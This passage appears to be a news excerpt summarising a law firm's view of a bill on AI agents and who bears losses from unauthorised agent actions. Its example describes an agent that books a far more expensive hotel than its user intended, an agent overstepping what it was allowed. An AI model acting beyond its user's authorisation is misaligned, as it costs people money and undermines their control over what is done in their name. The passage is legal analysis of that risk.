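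The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. If the agent had passed the request to a second company's booking agent, the bill would require the user's permission for that handover, but the user, the hotel and the two providers would still have to argue over who pays. In July, the firm reported that the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee and likely to change.
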